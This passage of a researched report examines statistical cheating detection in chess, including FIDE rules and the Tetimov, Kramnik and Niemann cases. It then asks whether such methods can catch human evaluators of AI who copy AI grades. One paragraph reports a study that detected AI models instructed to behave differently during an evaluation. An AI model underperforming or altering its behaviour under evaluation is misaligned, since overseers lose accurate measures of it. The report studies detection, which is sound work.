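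A clean result is therefore weak evidence that someone worked unaided, unless the test would probably have caught the kind of help suspected. Turk and Polson write that a clean result from their own detector is "emphatically not evidence of innocence". Suppose one player in five cheats, and a test flags 1% of honest players. If the cheaters take so little help that the test catches only 15% of them, a clean result lowers the probability that a player cheated from 20% to about 18%. If the test catches 79% of them, the probability falls to 5%.

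A clean result can still rule out heavy copying. A player whose moves match the engine's exactly as often as the model predicts over a nine-round tournament has a z-score of zero. By the sample-size formula, a player who copied half of their 225 moves would score 7.5 on average, so a score of zero would be almost impossible. But a player who copied 11% of them, or between two and three moves per game, would still score zero or lower about one time in 20.

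## Who must prove what in chess: the rules and the decided cases

A player who took a little help can still get a normal score, and an honest player with an outdated rating can get a high one. FIDE therefore has rules on who must prove what. Its current Fair Play Regulations took effect on 18 November 2024, and the panel that decided FIDE's *Alleged bullying by GM Vladimir Kramnik* still applied them in July 2026.

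### The burden of proof

At FIDE, the Fair Play Commission investigates cheating cases and decides by majority vote whether to pursue them, and the Ethics and Disciplinary Commission judges them. Anyone with a FIDE identity number can file a written complaint. Unless the investigators unanimously dismiss the complaint, they must tell the accused player about it and accept statements and documents in reply.

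The Fair Play Commission normally has to prove that the player cheated. FIDE's regulations refer to Articles 16.13 to 16.16 of its Ethics and Disciplinary Code for the details, and panels applying the code ask whether they are comfortably satisfied that the player cheated. In its rules for supervised online events, FIDE (2021) adds that panels must consider how serious the allegation is. The more serious it is, the closer the standard comes to proof beyond reasonable doubt.

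A high enough z-score shifts the burden to the player.

| Evidence against the player | Who must prove what |
|---|---|
| A z-score above 4.25 online or 5.00 in person | FIDE presumes cheating, and the player must rebut the presumption |
| A z-score of 2.50 or more, with other evidence | The score supports the case, but the Fair Play Commission must still prove it |
| Physical or observational evidence alone | The Fair Play Commission must prove cheating |
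| Only an unsupported belief that the player is too strong for their rating | The complaint is manifestly unfounded |

Only scores from an approved method count, and Regan's is currently the only approved method. The article that creates the presumption does not set a standard for rebutting it. Under the 2021 online rules, the player has to show that they more likely than not played honestly, a standard known as the balance of probabilities.

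In online games, FIDE may also treat a player as having cheated when the statistics are not sufficient but there is other evidence, such as video or the opinion of strong players, that the player "may have cheated". Taken literally, that is a much lower standard of proof than comfortable satisfaction.

FIDE has slightly loosened its rule against complaints based only on a player's rating. According to the list of changes in FIDE (2024), the previous regulations dismissed any complaint based solely on the assumption that someone was playing above their rating. The 2024 regulations dismiss such a complaint only if the assumption is "unsupported", so a complainant who supplies a proper analysis of the moves may get a hearing.

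### The first convictions that used statistics

In April 2017 FIDE's Ethics Commission, as it was then called, banned Ivan Tetimov and Arcangelo Ricciardi for two years each. These were the first FIDE disciplinary cases in which statistical evidence was taken into account. FIDE published the commission's reasons in 2018.

Tetimov, a Bulgarian rated 2158, scored 8 points from nine games at Benidorm in 2014. His opponents' average rating was 2185, so the Elo formula gives an expected score of about 4. For the last two hours of the ninth game, he held his left thumb over his left ear. The chief arbiter inspected his right ear afterwards and found nothing, but Tetimov became nervous and refused to let him look in the left one. Nobody found a device. Tetimov later said that he knew little Spanish, the witness he had asked for was not there, and the tournament director had told him he could refuse.

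The commission considered this suspicious but insufficient, and wrote that without the statistics it might have had to acquit him. Regan's test of 288 moves gave a combined z-score of 4.52, which decided the case.

The physical evidence against Ricciardi was much stronger. He was rated 1829 and scored 6 points from seven games at Imperia, Italy, in 2015, when his expected score based on his opponents' ratings was less than one. The chief arbiter noticed that he kept a thick shirt buttoned in a hot room, never left the board during play, and blinked rapidly before moving. Before the eighth round he set off a metal detector. Officials found a pendant around his neck, with wires running to a small box under his armpit. Ricciardi called it a lucky charm, refused a closer inspection and left the tournament.

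His lawyers argued that nobody had shown the pendant could send or receive anything. The commission replied that it did not need to know how the device worked if the circumstances together pointed to computer help. It thought the evidence was probably sufficient even without Regan's z-score of 4.37, so the statistics were decisive only in Tetimov's case.

Regan used the chess engine Rybka for the official tests and three others as checks. Their combined z-scores differed considerably:

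| Engine | Tetimov | Ricciardi |
|---|---|---|
| Rybka 3 (official test) | 4.52 | 4.37 |
| Houdini 4 | 4.50 | 4.99 |
| Komodo 10.2 | 4.69 | 5.13 |
| Stockfish 7 | 3.00 | 4.22 |

Neither official score would create a presumption under today's in-person threshold of 5.00. With Komodo, Ricciardi's would.

The choice of engine matters more in Tetimov's case. If the commission had thought, before seeing any statistics, that there was a one in ten chance he had cheated, the Stockfish result would have raised the odds of cheating to at most 82 to 1, because about one honest performance in 740 reaches its z-score of 3.00. That is a little below 99 to 1, where FIDE's range for comfortable satisfaction begins. The official score would have raised the odds to as much as about 36,000 to 1. One in ten is probably too low for a player who covered his ear for two hours and then refused a search, but the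 example shows how much the odds depended on the engine. The commission called the Stockfish result "slightly anomalous" and did not explain it.

Regan also told the commission that the likelihood of fair play by Tetimov was lower than the test's 1 in 300,000. That would follow only if the other evidence had already made cheating more likely than not. In its reasons, the commission warned against confusing the probability of a score with the probability of innocence in this way, but it accepted his conclusion without discussing the point.

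The procedure was careful in other ways. Regan raised both players' ratings before testing their moves, to 2260 for Tetimov and 1968 for Ricciardi, which made their good moves less surprising. The commission also asked Mark Watkins, a mathematician at the University of Sydney with no formal role at FIDE, to check Regan's evidence. But neither player attended the hearing or offered a rival analysis, so nobody argued their side.

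### When officials find a phone

Statistics matter much less when officials catch a player with a device. FIDE's *Alleged Cheating at 'Ljubljana Chess Festival 2025'* (2026) concerns a child who had a phone hidden in a shoe. Arbiters found the phone in a check after the fifth round, with the position from the child's game open on Chess.com. The investigators asked Regan for a report but did not rely on it, and the panel held that the report was not relevant.

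Under FIDE's rules an attempt to cheat counts as cheating, so the panel did not have to show that the phone had improved a single move. A normal z-score would not have helped the child, since the test would probably miss a few consultations of the phone in five games.

The panel imposed a two-year ban. It took into account that this was a first offence by an inexperienced minor with a low rating and no title. But it also counted the failure to reply against the child, as a lack of cooperation and a sign of no remorse. That seems harsh, because the officials had written to the child's mother and to an email address supplied by the arbiter, and the child may have had little say in whether anyone answered.

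Grandmasters caught with phones have also lost their titles. The Ljubljana panel cited Gaioz Nigalidze, who was banned for three years after hiding a phone in a toilet cubicle, and Igor Rausis, who was banned for six years for repeated violations.

It also cited Kirill Shevchenko, who used a phone during play. The first panel to hear his case banned him for three years, with one year suspended, and let him keep his grandmaster title. According to the appeal decision published by Chessdom, both Shevchenko and the Fair Play Commission appealed. FIDE then revoked the title.

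### Asking a player to prove a negative

None of these cases tested the presumption of cheating, because all of them had other evidence. In 2017 FIDE's anti-cheating committee did not think Regan's system was ready to decide a case alone. Regan wanted a z-score above 5 for that, though he thought a case could be made for 4.75 or 4.5.

Three years later, FIDE's *Anti-Cheating Regulations* (2020), a proposal to its congress, would have set a single threshold of 4.25. This was far too low for in-person play, where cheating is much rarer. At Regan's lower base rate, the odds that a player who reaches the threshold cheated are only about 9 to 1, even if every cheater reaches it.

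Critics of any such presumption object that it requires an honest player to prove a negative. A player who used no device has no device use to explain, and may have no record of the hours spent thinking. If the player has no evidence to offer, FIDE can convict on the score alone.

FIDE's answer is partly legal. Its Ethics Commission held in the Tetimov case that sports discipline does not follow criminal law and that the presumption of innocence does not apply. Once the accuser has made a case that would succeed if unanswered, the accused must answer it. FIDE also set the thresholds so that, by its own estimate, a score that reaches them is enough on its own to meet the standard of comfortable satisfaction. On this view, the presumption against the player applies only because the Fair Play Commission has already proved its case.

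Until 2024, FIDE's regulations included a comment that weighed the right to a level playing field against the accused player's right to privacy and to play without undue distress. The first right could override the second when there was a suspicion of cheating, but privacy took priority if the allegation was unfounded. FIDE deleted the comment from the current version.

Doping law offers an imperfect precedent. In many doping cases the laboratory has found a banned substance in the athlete's body, and the athlete has to explain how it got there. Tornelo's *International sports law and chess* compares such strict-liability offences to speeding, where a driver is guilty even if the speedometer was broken. But that driver was in fact going too fast. A z-score does not establish any comparable fact, because the dispute is over whether the player had help.

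Watkins suggested to the Ethics Commission that a closer comparison was the athlete biological passport, an anti-doping programme that also relies on statistics. The Court of Arbitration for Sport, which hears appeals from many sports, has held that an abnormal passport result does not in itself mean the athlete broke the rules, but the athlete has to explain it. Watkins thought z-scores should work the same way and matter most when the player has no credible alternative explanation.

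An accused player has some possible defences. In its reasons, the commission mentioned challenging Regan's inputs, such as his estimate of the player's rating, and showing that the player had prepared the moves at home. It did not exclude other defences. Watkins thought a rival statistical analysis would carry more weight than an attack on Regan's method. In supervised online events, organisers may also record players on camera and have them share their screens, so an honest player may have a recording to use as evidence.

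A player who proves that an accusation rested on a wrong number could still be convicted if the panel requires proof of honesty on the balance of probabilities. Suppose an online player has a z-score of 4.3 over 225 moves and proves that their rating was 300 points too low. Based on the earlier estimate of how an outdated rating inflates the score, the correction lowers it by about 1.5, to 2.8. About one honest performance in 390 scores that high. If 1% of online players cheat, the odds that this one did could still be as high as 4 to 1.

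It would be fairer to treat the presumption as never having arisen, since the corrected score is below the threshold. The Fair Play Commission would then need other evidence. The article that creates the presumption does not rule this out, but FIDE could usefully make it explicit.

Few players could produce a rival analysis without help. They would need a statistician, hours of engine time and enough detail to repeat Regan's test, which runs on his proprietary software. FIDE appointed an independent expert in the Tetimov case, but the 2024 regulations do not entitle every accused player to one. A presumption that a player can rebut only at great expense is close to a conviction, so the objection is strongest when the accused player has little money and no recording.

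### Unfounded accusations

FIDE also punishes people who accuse others without good grounds. It sanctioned Veselin Topalov and his manager after the 2006 world championship match, during which the manager published the faulty match figures against Kramnik. In 2009 it sanctioned Shakhriyar Mamedyarov, who had accused an opponent of cheating because the opponent's moves were the first choice of the engine Rybka.

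Under the current rules, an accuser needs "acceptable grounds" for a reasonable suspicion. The rule mainly targets accusations that spread to other players or on social media. Players may still report a suspicion privately to an arbiter during a tournament, so that officials can watch the person concerned. FIDE also requires everyone involved to keep complaints confidential until the investigation ends.

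Kramnik, once the target of such an accusation, became the respondent in the largest case of this kind. Between September 2023 and October 2025 he posted statistics about named players on X, often with remarks such as "draw your own conclusions". In May 2024 he listed twelve leading players under a heading that called Chess.com's Titled Tuesday events "Cheating Tuesdays". FIDE's Management Board and its Fair Play Commission both brought complaints, and the Commission alleged that he had also targeted children as young as ten.

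The Fair Play Commission asked Regan, David Smerdon and the chess statistician Jeff Sonas to assess Kramnik's claims, and also drew on Rosenthal's study of Nakamura's streaks. All of them considered the streaks consistent with normal play. Smerdon applied Kramnik's parameters to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found only ordinary statistical variation. Regan found no evidence of cheating in the Titled Tuesday games of Nakamura or of Daniel Naroditsky, another of Kramnik's main targets. The experts also objected to using accuracy figures and performance ratings as proof of misconduct.

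Kramnik replied that they had misunderstood him. He said he looked for "overperforming" streaks, not just winning ones, and was asking for investigations rather than accusing anyone. But he had not fully disclosed his method or his team's qualifications, and he refused to answer the investigators' questions because he disputed their jurisdiction. The three-member disciplinary panel concluded that the experts had worked from fragments and could not definitively show that his system was unreliable.

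The majority still ruled against him. It held that anyone who publicly links named players to cheating needs adequate grounds at the time, and that his own unvalidated method did not provide them. It did not require an outright accusation, because a reasonable reader would have understood the posts to mean that a player had cheated. Even if his figures justified a private inquiry, they did not justify publication when FIDE had a confidential channel for reports.

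The panel's chairman, Khaled Arfa, disagreed about the accusations. He argued that publishing statistics is not an accusation, and that it was wrong to fault the method when the experts could not refute it. He also thought Kramnik had reasonable grounds for suspicion, because other leading players had publicly complained about cheating in the same events.

The majority has the better argument about the method. Accusers should not benefit from keeping their method secret when that secrecy prevents anyone from testing their figures. General complaints about cheating in an event are also weak evidence about any particular player. Arfa's worry about where analysis ends and accusation begins is harder to dismiss, because a researcher who publishes unusual results with the players' names might face the same charge.

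In July 2026, the panel upheld eight of the eleven charges. It was unanimous only on cyberbullying and on failing to be a role model. By two votes to one, it found Kramnik guilty of unjustified and reckless accusations, psychological abuse, two breaches of the duty to respect others' dignity, and failing to cooperate. It noted that at least one player had suffered panic attacks and withdrawn from competition. Naroditsky had died in October 2025. The Fair Play Commission mentioned his death for context but did not suggest that Kramnik had caused it.

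The three dismissed charges concerned integrity and honesty, accountability, and reputational harm. On the first two, the panel found that the complainants had not shown which acts broke the rules. It also noted that Kramnik had offered to cooperate with FIDE on detecting cheating. It rejected the third because the players whose reputations were at stake had not brought the claim themselves. The panel set aside evidence it did not consider reliable enough. It also criticised the complainants for supplying links to posts without copies, since a linked page can change or disappear before an appeal.

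The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a fine of €25,000. The panel imposed a two-year worldwide ban on Kramnik, suspended the second year provided he commits no further offence for three years, and ordered him to do 12 months of unpaid work for the chess community. He could appeal within 21 days of receiving the decision.

### Private platforms and the Niemann dispute

The panel in Kramnik's case also said that nobody responsible for Regan's model or the platforms' systems uses them to publish data about named individuals. But Chess.com had published such data about the American grandmaster Hans Niemann in a 72-page report in October 2022.

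A month earlier, Niemann had beaten Magnus Carlsen at the Sinquefield Cup, an in-person tournament in St. Louis, and Carlsen had withdrawn. Niemann admitted cheating online when he was younger but denied ever cheating in person. Chess.com closed his account and concluded in a report that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, some for prize money. It did not claim to have proof that he had cheated in person. Regan examined Niemann's in-person games from the previous two years and found no evidence of cheating.

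These findings are compatible because they concern different games. Regan's result is good evidence against heavy engine use across those two years, but not against help with a move or two in the game against Carlsen. Niemann sued Chess.com, Carlsen and others for $100 million. The parties settled in August 2023, and Chess.com restored his account.

FIDE's ethics commission later considered whether Carlsen's withdrawal was itself an accusation. Arfa relied on the commission's decision in his dissent in Kramnik's case. According to FIDE's record of the dissent, the commission had recognised that a person can have sufficient grounds for suspicion even if a full inquiry later finds no cheating.

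Chess.com investigated Niemann, judged him and excluded him from its own service. In a FIDE case, by contrast, the Fair Play Commission must persuade a separate panel, which publishes its reasons and any dissents, and the player can appeal. Chess.com's process is much faster, which matters to a company that closes so many accounts for cheating. In the Ljubljana case, FIDE's decision came about 11 months after the arbiters found the phone, although the panel itself needed only the last three.

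Under FIDE's rules, a platform's own cheating checks count only as "an indication that requires further investigation" in official FIDE events, and organisers may not leave all fair-play matters to the platform. In other events, arbiters cannot overrule the platform, and organisers must tell players this in advance.

FIDE also lets organisers act on less proof when the consequences are smaller. Under the 2021 online rules, organisers may disqualify a player on suspicion, without finding that the player cheated, and may make that decision final. But the penalty does not extend to in-person chess without more evidence, and the player can still appeal against any wider sanction.

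## Whether an expected-performance model can be built for evaluators

An expected-performance model for evaluators would predict the grades an honest evaluator would give, as Regan's model predicts chess moves. No published work seems to apply chess methods to people who evaluate AI, so the comparison with chess is untested. Each of the four inputs to Regan's model would need a replacement.

| Input in chess | Possible replacement | Main difficulty |
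|---|---|---|
| The engine's value for each move | A trusted answer key, or a reference AI's answers | Experts disagree, and the AI may be wrong |
| The player's Elo rating | A skill estimate from earlier supervised work | Supervised work is expensive, and skill changes |
| The moves | Grades, labels or error reports | A grade offers few alternatives |
| The difficulty of each position | Other people's results on the same item | Many people have to grade the same item unaided |

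A chess engine puts a value on every move, so Regan's model can distinguish small mistakes from large ones. An answer key for grading is usually cruder, and people have to make it. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a common method. Two people coded the same 200 turns of conversation, and the researchers kept only the items on which both agreed (86–96%, depending on the question). The discarded items were probably among the hardest, so a key made this way covers easy work better than difficult work.

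An employer could use a strong AI's answers as the reference instead. The model would then measure how closely a person agrees with that AI rather than how well the person grades. Chess engines are strong enough to avoid this problem, but the leading AI judges were right only 71% of the time on the safety dataset mentioned earlier.

The replacement for the Elo rating has to come from supervised work. If a company estimates an evaluator's skill from grades they gave at home, and they used AI from the start, the estimate will include the AI's help and their later grades will look normal.

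Grades also carry less information than moves. A chess player usually has dozens of legal moves, while a grader may have only two answers or five scores to choose from. Written error reports are more revealing than grades, because two people working separately are unlikely to report the same non-existent error in a legal brief.

Task difficulty is the hardest input to replace. Regan's model calculates the difficulty of a chess position from the engine's values, so it can handle a position that nobody has played before. Nothing comparable exists for a legal brief, so an employer would have to learn how hard the brief is to grade from other evaluators' results, and be sure that those evaluators had worked unaided.

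### Statistics from examinations

Examiners estimate difficulty from other people's results with item response theory. Its basic version, the Rasch model, gives each person an ability *θ* and each item a difficulty *b*. The chance of a right answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *b*))).

A person whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. An advantage of one unit raises the chance to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%. This is the Elo formula in different units, with the item in place of the opponent. One unit equals about 174 Elo points. A common extension multiplies the advantage, *θ* − *b*, by the item's discrimination, which measures how sharply the item separates more able people from less able ones.

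These estimates need many test-takers. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the extended model to the answers of up to 192 AI models on eight safety benchmarks. The estimates were unstable with so few models; datasets on human test-takers often cover thousands of people. The researchers split the AI models into two halves and picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. A statistical correction raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Few employers are likely to have even 192 evaluators who have all graded the same items.

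Once the model gives every answer a probability, examiners can use person-fit statistics to check whether a person's pattern of right and wrong answers is plausible. To calculate one of these, *l*_z, an examiner adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the answers the person gave, subtracts the total expected at the person's ability, and divides by the standard deviation. A strongly negative result means the pattern is unlikely.

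Suppose a person has a 90% chance on each of 10 easy items and a 10% chance on each of 10 hard ones. The most typical result is nine easy items right and one hard one. The logarithms then add up to −6.5, exactly the expected total, so *l*_z is zero. Someone who gets five of each right also has 10 right answers, but the logarithms add up to −24.1. The standard deviation is 2.95, which gives

*l*_z = (−24.1 + 6.5) / 2.95 = −6.0.

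Help on the hard items could produce this pattern, but so could carelessness on the easy ones or an unusual education.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested person-fit on AI models instructed to behave with maximum caution during an evaluation. When the instruction affected only part of the test, person-fit flagged 90–97% of the runs. When it affected every item, person-fit flagged only 35%, because the model's answers looked like those of a different, ordinary model. Comparing the result with the same model's earlier ability estimate flagged 84% of these runs. Person-fit's false-alarm rate of 10% is far too high to justify accusing anyone. Although the test-takers were not people, person-fit should also have trouble detecting people who get help on every item. An evaluator who does so may look like a more able evaluator, and the employer would need a record of past ability to notice the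 change.

Person-fit measures may also flag many honest people. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compares human and AI-generated answers on two seven-item scales, one about computer skills and one about mobile devices. By one common measure, 38% of the human records and 43% of the AI records on the computer scale were more regular than the statistical model predicts. On the mobile scale, the figures were 37% and 53%.

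Answer-copying statistics compare a test-taker's answers with those of a suspected source. *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications* (Romero, Riascos and Jara, 2014) describes a z-score with the same formula as Regan's move-matching test. It counts answers that match the source's, rather than moves that match an engine's, and uses the probability that an honest test-taker would give the source's answer to each item. The paper proves that, if these probabilities are correct, no other test based on the number of matches is better at catching copying. Examiners have to estimate the probabilities, and different estimates gave different error rates on Colombian school examinations.

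An evaluator would be suspected of copying from the AI. This is probably harder to detect than copying from another student, because students make more mistakes for a copier to repeat. Even for copying between students, *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) cites simulations from 1997 in which an index for detecting copied answers worked well only if a student had copied at least 20% of an 80-item test, or 30% of a 40-item one.

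### Why agreement with an AI says little

Honest experts often agree with a good AI. In *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), four chess players rated between 1800 and 2200 and an AI judge checked 50 claims from AI-written chess commentary. Each player agreed with the judge on 69–83% of the claims, and pairs of players agreed with each other on 73–91%, so the AI's verdicts looked much like those of a fifth player. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether a language model can join a group of human annotators without standing out.

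Suppose honest experts agree with an AI on 90% of items, and an evaluator copies a fifth of their grades from it. By the sample-size formula used for chess, the number of items needed for an average z-score of 5 is

5² × 0.9 / (0.2² × 0.1) = 5,625.

The figure for a chess player rated 2100 was 625. Nine out of ten copied grades match the ones the evaluator would have given anyway, so copying raises agreement only from 90% to 92%. To notice that increase, an employer would have to predict each person's honest agreement rate to well within two percentage points. The four chess players' rates differed by as much as 14 points, although some of that gap is luck, since there were only 50 claims.

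### The AI's mistakes as evidence

Agreement with the AI is much stronger evidence of copying when the AI is wrong. Suppose an honest expert has a 97% chance of giving the AI's answer when that answer is right. A match then multiplies the odds that the expert copied by only 1.03 (1/0.97). If an honest expert has a 10% chance of making the same mistake as the AI, a match on that mistake multiplies the odds by 10.

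The table applies these two chances to 1,000 items, of which the AI gets 920 right and 80 wrong. As before, an honest expert agrees with the AI on 90% of all the items.

| | AI right (920 items) | AI wrong (80 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Matches expected of an honest expert | 892.4 | 8.0 |
| Standard deviation | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Matches expected if the expert copies a fifth of the grades | 897.9 | 22.4 |
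| Average z-score of the copier | 1.1 | 5.4 |

The AI's 80 mistakes provide far more evidence than its 920 right answers. Reaching an average z-score of 5 takes about 70 mistakes, which this AI would make in about 870 items. That is less than a sixth of the 5,625 items needed when the employer counts all matches together.

The calculation depends heavily on the 10% figure. Some wrong answers are tempting to people too, perhaps because the rubric is ambiguous or the brief contains a misleading sentence. An honest expert who actually makes the same mistake as the AI 30% of the time will match it on about 24 of the 80 items. An employer who expected eight would calculate a z-score of 6.0 and accuse an honest person. This is the same error as testing a chess player against an outdated rating, and it also grows with the number of items.

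The employer also may not know which AI the evaluator consulted. When one leading AI judge is wrong, another makes the same error about 60% of the time, by the rough estimate given earlier. If the employer checks the grades against a different model from the one the evaluator used, the copier's average z-score in the example falls from 5.4 to about 3.

Shared mistakes can also come from sources other than AI. Topaz and Bahl describe a take-home economics examination at Brown University in 2026, in which many students proved a result by the same convoluted argument, although a short direct proof was standard. ChatGPT gave the same argument when the professor entered the questions. But some study partners also handed in nearly identical papers with identical errors, and those errors could have come from working together.

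Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, tried to make AI assistants produce distinctive mistakes. They took multiple-choice questions with pictures, chose a wrong answer to each at random, and altered the picture slightly to steer AI assistants towards that answer. When a student gave the chosen wrong answer, they weighted the match by how much more likely it was for a student copying from an AI than for an honest student.

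The alterations usually failed. On average, the assistants gave the chosen wrong answer on 2–8% of the questions they had previously answered correctly, depending on the dataset. But when an alteration worked, it tended to work repeatedly, so the researchers could collect 20 questions that reliably misled at least one of three assistants. They calculated that a test made of these questions would flag at least 95% of students who copied all their answers from one of the three, and fewer than 8 in 10,000 honest students. If 1% of students copied, at least 93% of those flagged would be copiers.

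These rates were calculated from five researchers' estimates of how often an honest student would choose each wrong answer, not measured on real students. When Braun and colleagues replaced the estimates with a very cautious 50% for every question, the false-alarm rate rose to about 2%, and the 93% fell to about 32%. The test also worked for one assistant they had not used to design it. For two others, it could catch 95% of copiers only by flagging about 26% of honest students.

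An employer can use mistakes as evidence only if it knows where the AI is wrong. If it had a trusted answer key for every item, it would not need the evaluator, but it can plant cases with known answers in a small part of the work. An evaluator who keeps endorsing the AI's mistakes on those cases is a poor check on the AI, whether or not they copied its answers.

### Scoring evaluators without an answer key

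Peer prediction scores people's answers by comparing them with one another when nobody knows the right ones. Simple agreement can't be the score, because people who copy from the same AI agree with each other. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the agreement that remains after accounting for the AI's answers.

The employer first has an AI label the items, then groups together all the items that received the same label. Within each group, the score for a worker is

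(agreement with a colleague on the same item) − (agreement with that colleague across different items).

The second term removes the agreement that two people would reach by favouring the same label. The worker's final score is the average over the groups, weighted by group size.

Suppose two honest workers review the online comments that the AI labelled toxic. They agree that 60% are toxic and 20% are harmless, and they disagree on the other 20%, so their answers to the same comment match 80% of the time. Each worker says "toxic" 70% of the time, so their answers to two different comments would match 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. An honest worker's score is the difference, 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. A worker who copies the AI says "toxic" every time and matches an honest colleague 70% of the time, whether the comment is the same or not, so the copier's score is zero.

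For this to work, the answers of two honest workers must have more in common, beyond what the employer's AI-generated labels explain, than those of two copiers or of a copier and an honest worker. Zhang and colleagues tested this condition with five language models. It generally held when the employer's labels and the copied ones came from the same model, but it could fail when they came from different models. A guarantee against every way of mixing one's own answers with an AI's would need a stronger condition, that the employer's labels explain almost everything in the copied ones. That condition failed even when both sets came from the same model.

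Zhang and colleagues used two collections of human labels. In the first, workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. In the second, workers on Prolific compared 10,461 pairs of AI answers, with two ordinary labellers and two experts per pair. The researchers treated these people as honest and replaced some of them with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. Each type of cheater made up between 0% and 20% of the workers.

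The table gives each score's average AUROC for telling honest workers from cheaters.

| Task | Score that allows for the AI's labels | Same score without the AI's labels | Simple agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Offensive comments | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Toxic comments | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Preferences between AI answers | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Allowing for the AI's labels made little difference on the first three tasks but a lot on the fourth, which is the closest to an evaluator's work. In the least favourable tenth of the simulated crowds, the new score's AUROC on that task was at most 0.77. The figure for the older version, which ignores AI labels, was 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Even when the employer had AI labels for only half the items, the new score beat the older version in nearly every test.

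An AUROC of 0.85 means that an honest worker scores below a cheater in 15% of pairs. That may be good enough to judge the quality of a dataset or decide whom to check more closely, but not to accuse anyone. The simulated AI users copied every answer, so the results don't show how well the score detects occasional AI use. The method also needs several people to grade each item, which is expensive when the graders are lawyers or doctors. It would also give a low score to an expert who is right when colleagues are wrong.

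Better AI models may make the method less useful. If the two honest workers in the earlier example both accepted 96% of the AI's "toxic" labels, both rejected 2%, and disagreed on 2%, their score would fall from 0.22 to about 0.04, close to the copier's zero. The strongest model that Zhang and colleagues tested was GPT-4. They warn that if AI clearly surpasses people at a task, people's remaining agreement may no longer reflect the truth, and the score could reward shared errors.

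### Comparing people with their own past work

An employer could instead compare an evaluator's work with their own past work. Keren notes that investigators can judge suspicious chess play against how people in general play or how that player usually plays. Turk and Polson propose a test of the second kind, in which the investigator measures the difference between a player's recent and earlier games, then repeatedly shuffles the games between the two groups and measures again. If the original difference is larger than nearly all those from the shuffled groups, the player's style has probably changed. Turk and Polson estimate that a few dozen to a few hundred games are enough to describe a style.

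Chess players have recognisable habits. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a separate model on the past games of each of 400 players, then used the models to identify who had played a new set of games. The models identified the right player 98% of the time from 100 games, but only 11% of the time from ten games with the first 15 turns of each removed. Mistakes were especially revealing, and using only bad mistakes raised the accuracy slightly, from 98.3% to 98.9%. The models needed a lot of training data. When trained on 5,000 of a player's games, they predicted that player's moves better than a general model of human play did, but when trained on 1,000 they did worse.

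The same group later developed a method that needs only 100 past games per player (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*). It picked the right player out of 2,844 candidates 98% of the time, or 86% without the opening moves. Among high-ranked players, accuracy fell to 31%. One reason may be that the researchers trained the method on amateurs. Another is that the strongest players often choose the best move, which leaves less room for personal habits. Expert evaluators who usually give the right grade may be hard to tell apart for the same reason.

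Neither study tested whether a change of style reveals help from an engine. The methods may be better suited to finding traded accounts, because a new person behind an old account would change the whole pattern of decisions. Both papers also warn that such methods could reveal who is behind an anonymous account. A company that kept similar profiles of its evaluators could identify them in surveys they had answered anonymously.

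The main weakness of personal records is that an honest evaluator's results can change. Suppose an evaluator's accuracy rises from 80% to 85% after a few months of practice with a rubric. Over the next 1,000 items, the old record predicts 800 correct grades with a standard deviation of 12.6, but the evaluator gets 850 right, a z-score of 4.0. Fatigue lowers accuracy, so an evaluator whose record comes from the end of long shifts may seem to improve suddenly after a holiday. A new type of brief changes the difficulty of the work. A new version of the AI under review can change how often an honest evaluator agrees with it, even if the evaluator grades the same way as before.

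Even a very large change in performance can be hard to interpret. The 59 students who finished the Brown course averaged 95.7 out of 100 on the take-home midterm and 48.8 on the supervised final. The professor concluded that at least 50 students in the original class of 86 had used AI. Others attributed the drop to anxiety or a harder final.

Topaz and Bahl tested these explanations by checking whether the students who did well on one examination also did well on the other. If anxiety or a harder paper had lowered everyone's score by a similar amount, the two sets of scores should still have correlated at about 0.4 to 0.7. The correlation at Brown was 0.06, compared with nearly 0.6 in earlier studies that tested the same people with and without supervision.

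This could be because students submitted midterm answers that were not their own, or because the final tested substantially different knowledge. Topaz and Bahl concluded that they could not tell from the scores which explanation was right, or which students, if any, had used AI.

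## Supervised tests and planted cases

Nobody watched the Brown students take their midterm, so the professor had to guess from the scores who had used AI. An employer can avoid such guesswork by supervising the test. The difficulty is then keeping outside help away.

### Security at chess tournaments

The FIDE/ACP Anti-Cheating Committee's *Proposal* (2014), written with the Association of Chess Professionals, describes rules due to take effect that year. Players could no longer bring a phone, or any other device able to analyse or transmit chess moves, into the playing venue. Anyone caught with one would normally lose the game. Arbiters could search clothes and bags in private. The committee wanted a milder rule for amateurs who come straight from work, which would let them bring a phone into the building but not carry it during play.

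FIDE's *Fair Play Protection Measures* (2024) sort tournaments into three levels of protection. The strictest level applies to FIDE's world events and to tournaments with prize funds above €100,000. Nair's *FIDE World Cup 2025* (2025) describes its use in Goa, India, where nine officials began searching the hall nearly two hours before play. They scanned players at the entrance, counted their trips to the toilet and checked some of them again at the end of the day. The European Chess Union's *European Anti-cheating rules* forbid players to bring their own pens and watches. At the 2026 Candidates tournament, FIDE let players leave the venue during a game only with permission and an arbiter beside them.

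Each measure blocks a different kind of help.

| Measure | Help it aims to exclude |
|---|---|
| Device ban and secure storage | Looking up the position on a phone |
| Scanners that detect wireless signals | A hidden device that is transmitting |
| Scanners that detect semiconductors | A hidden device, even if it is switched off |
| A 15-minute delay on broadcasts | Timely advice from someone following the game online |
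| Taking electronics from spectators | Advice from someone in the hall with an engine |
| An arbiter who accompanies departing players | A phone or a helper outside the venue |

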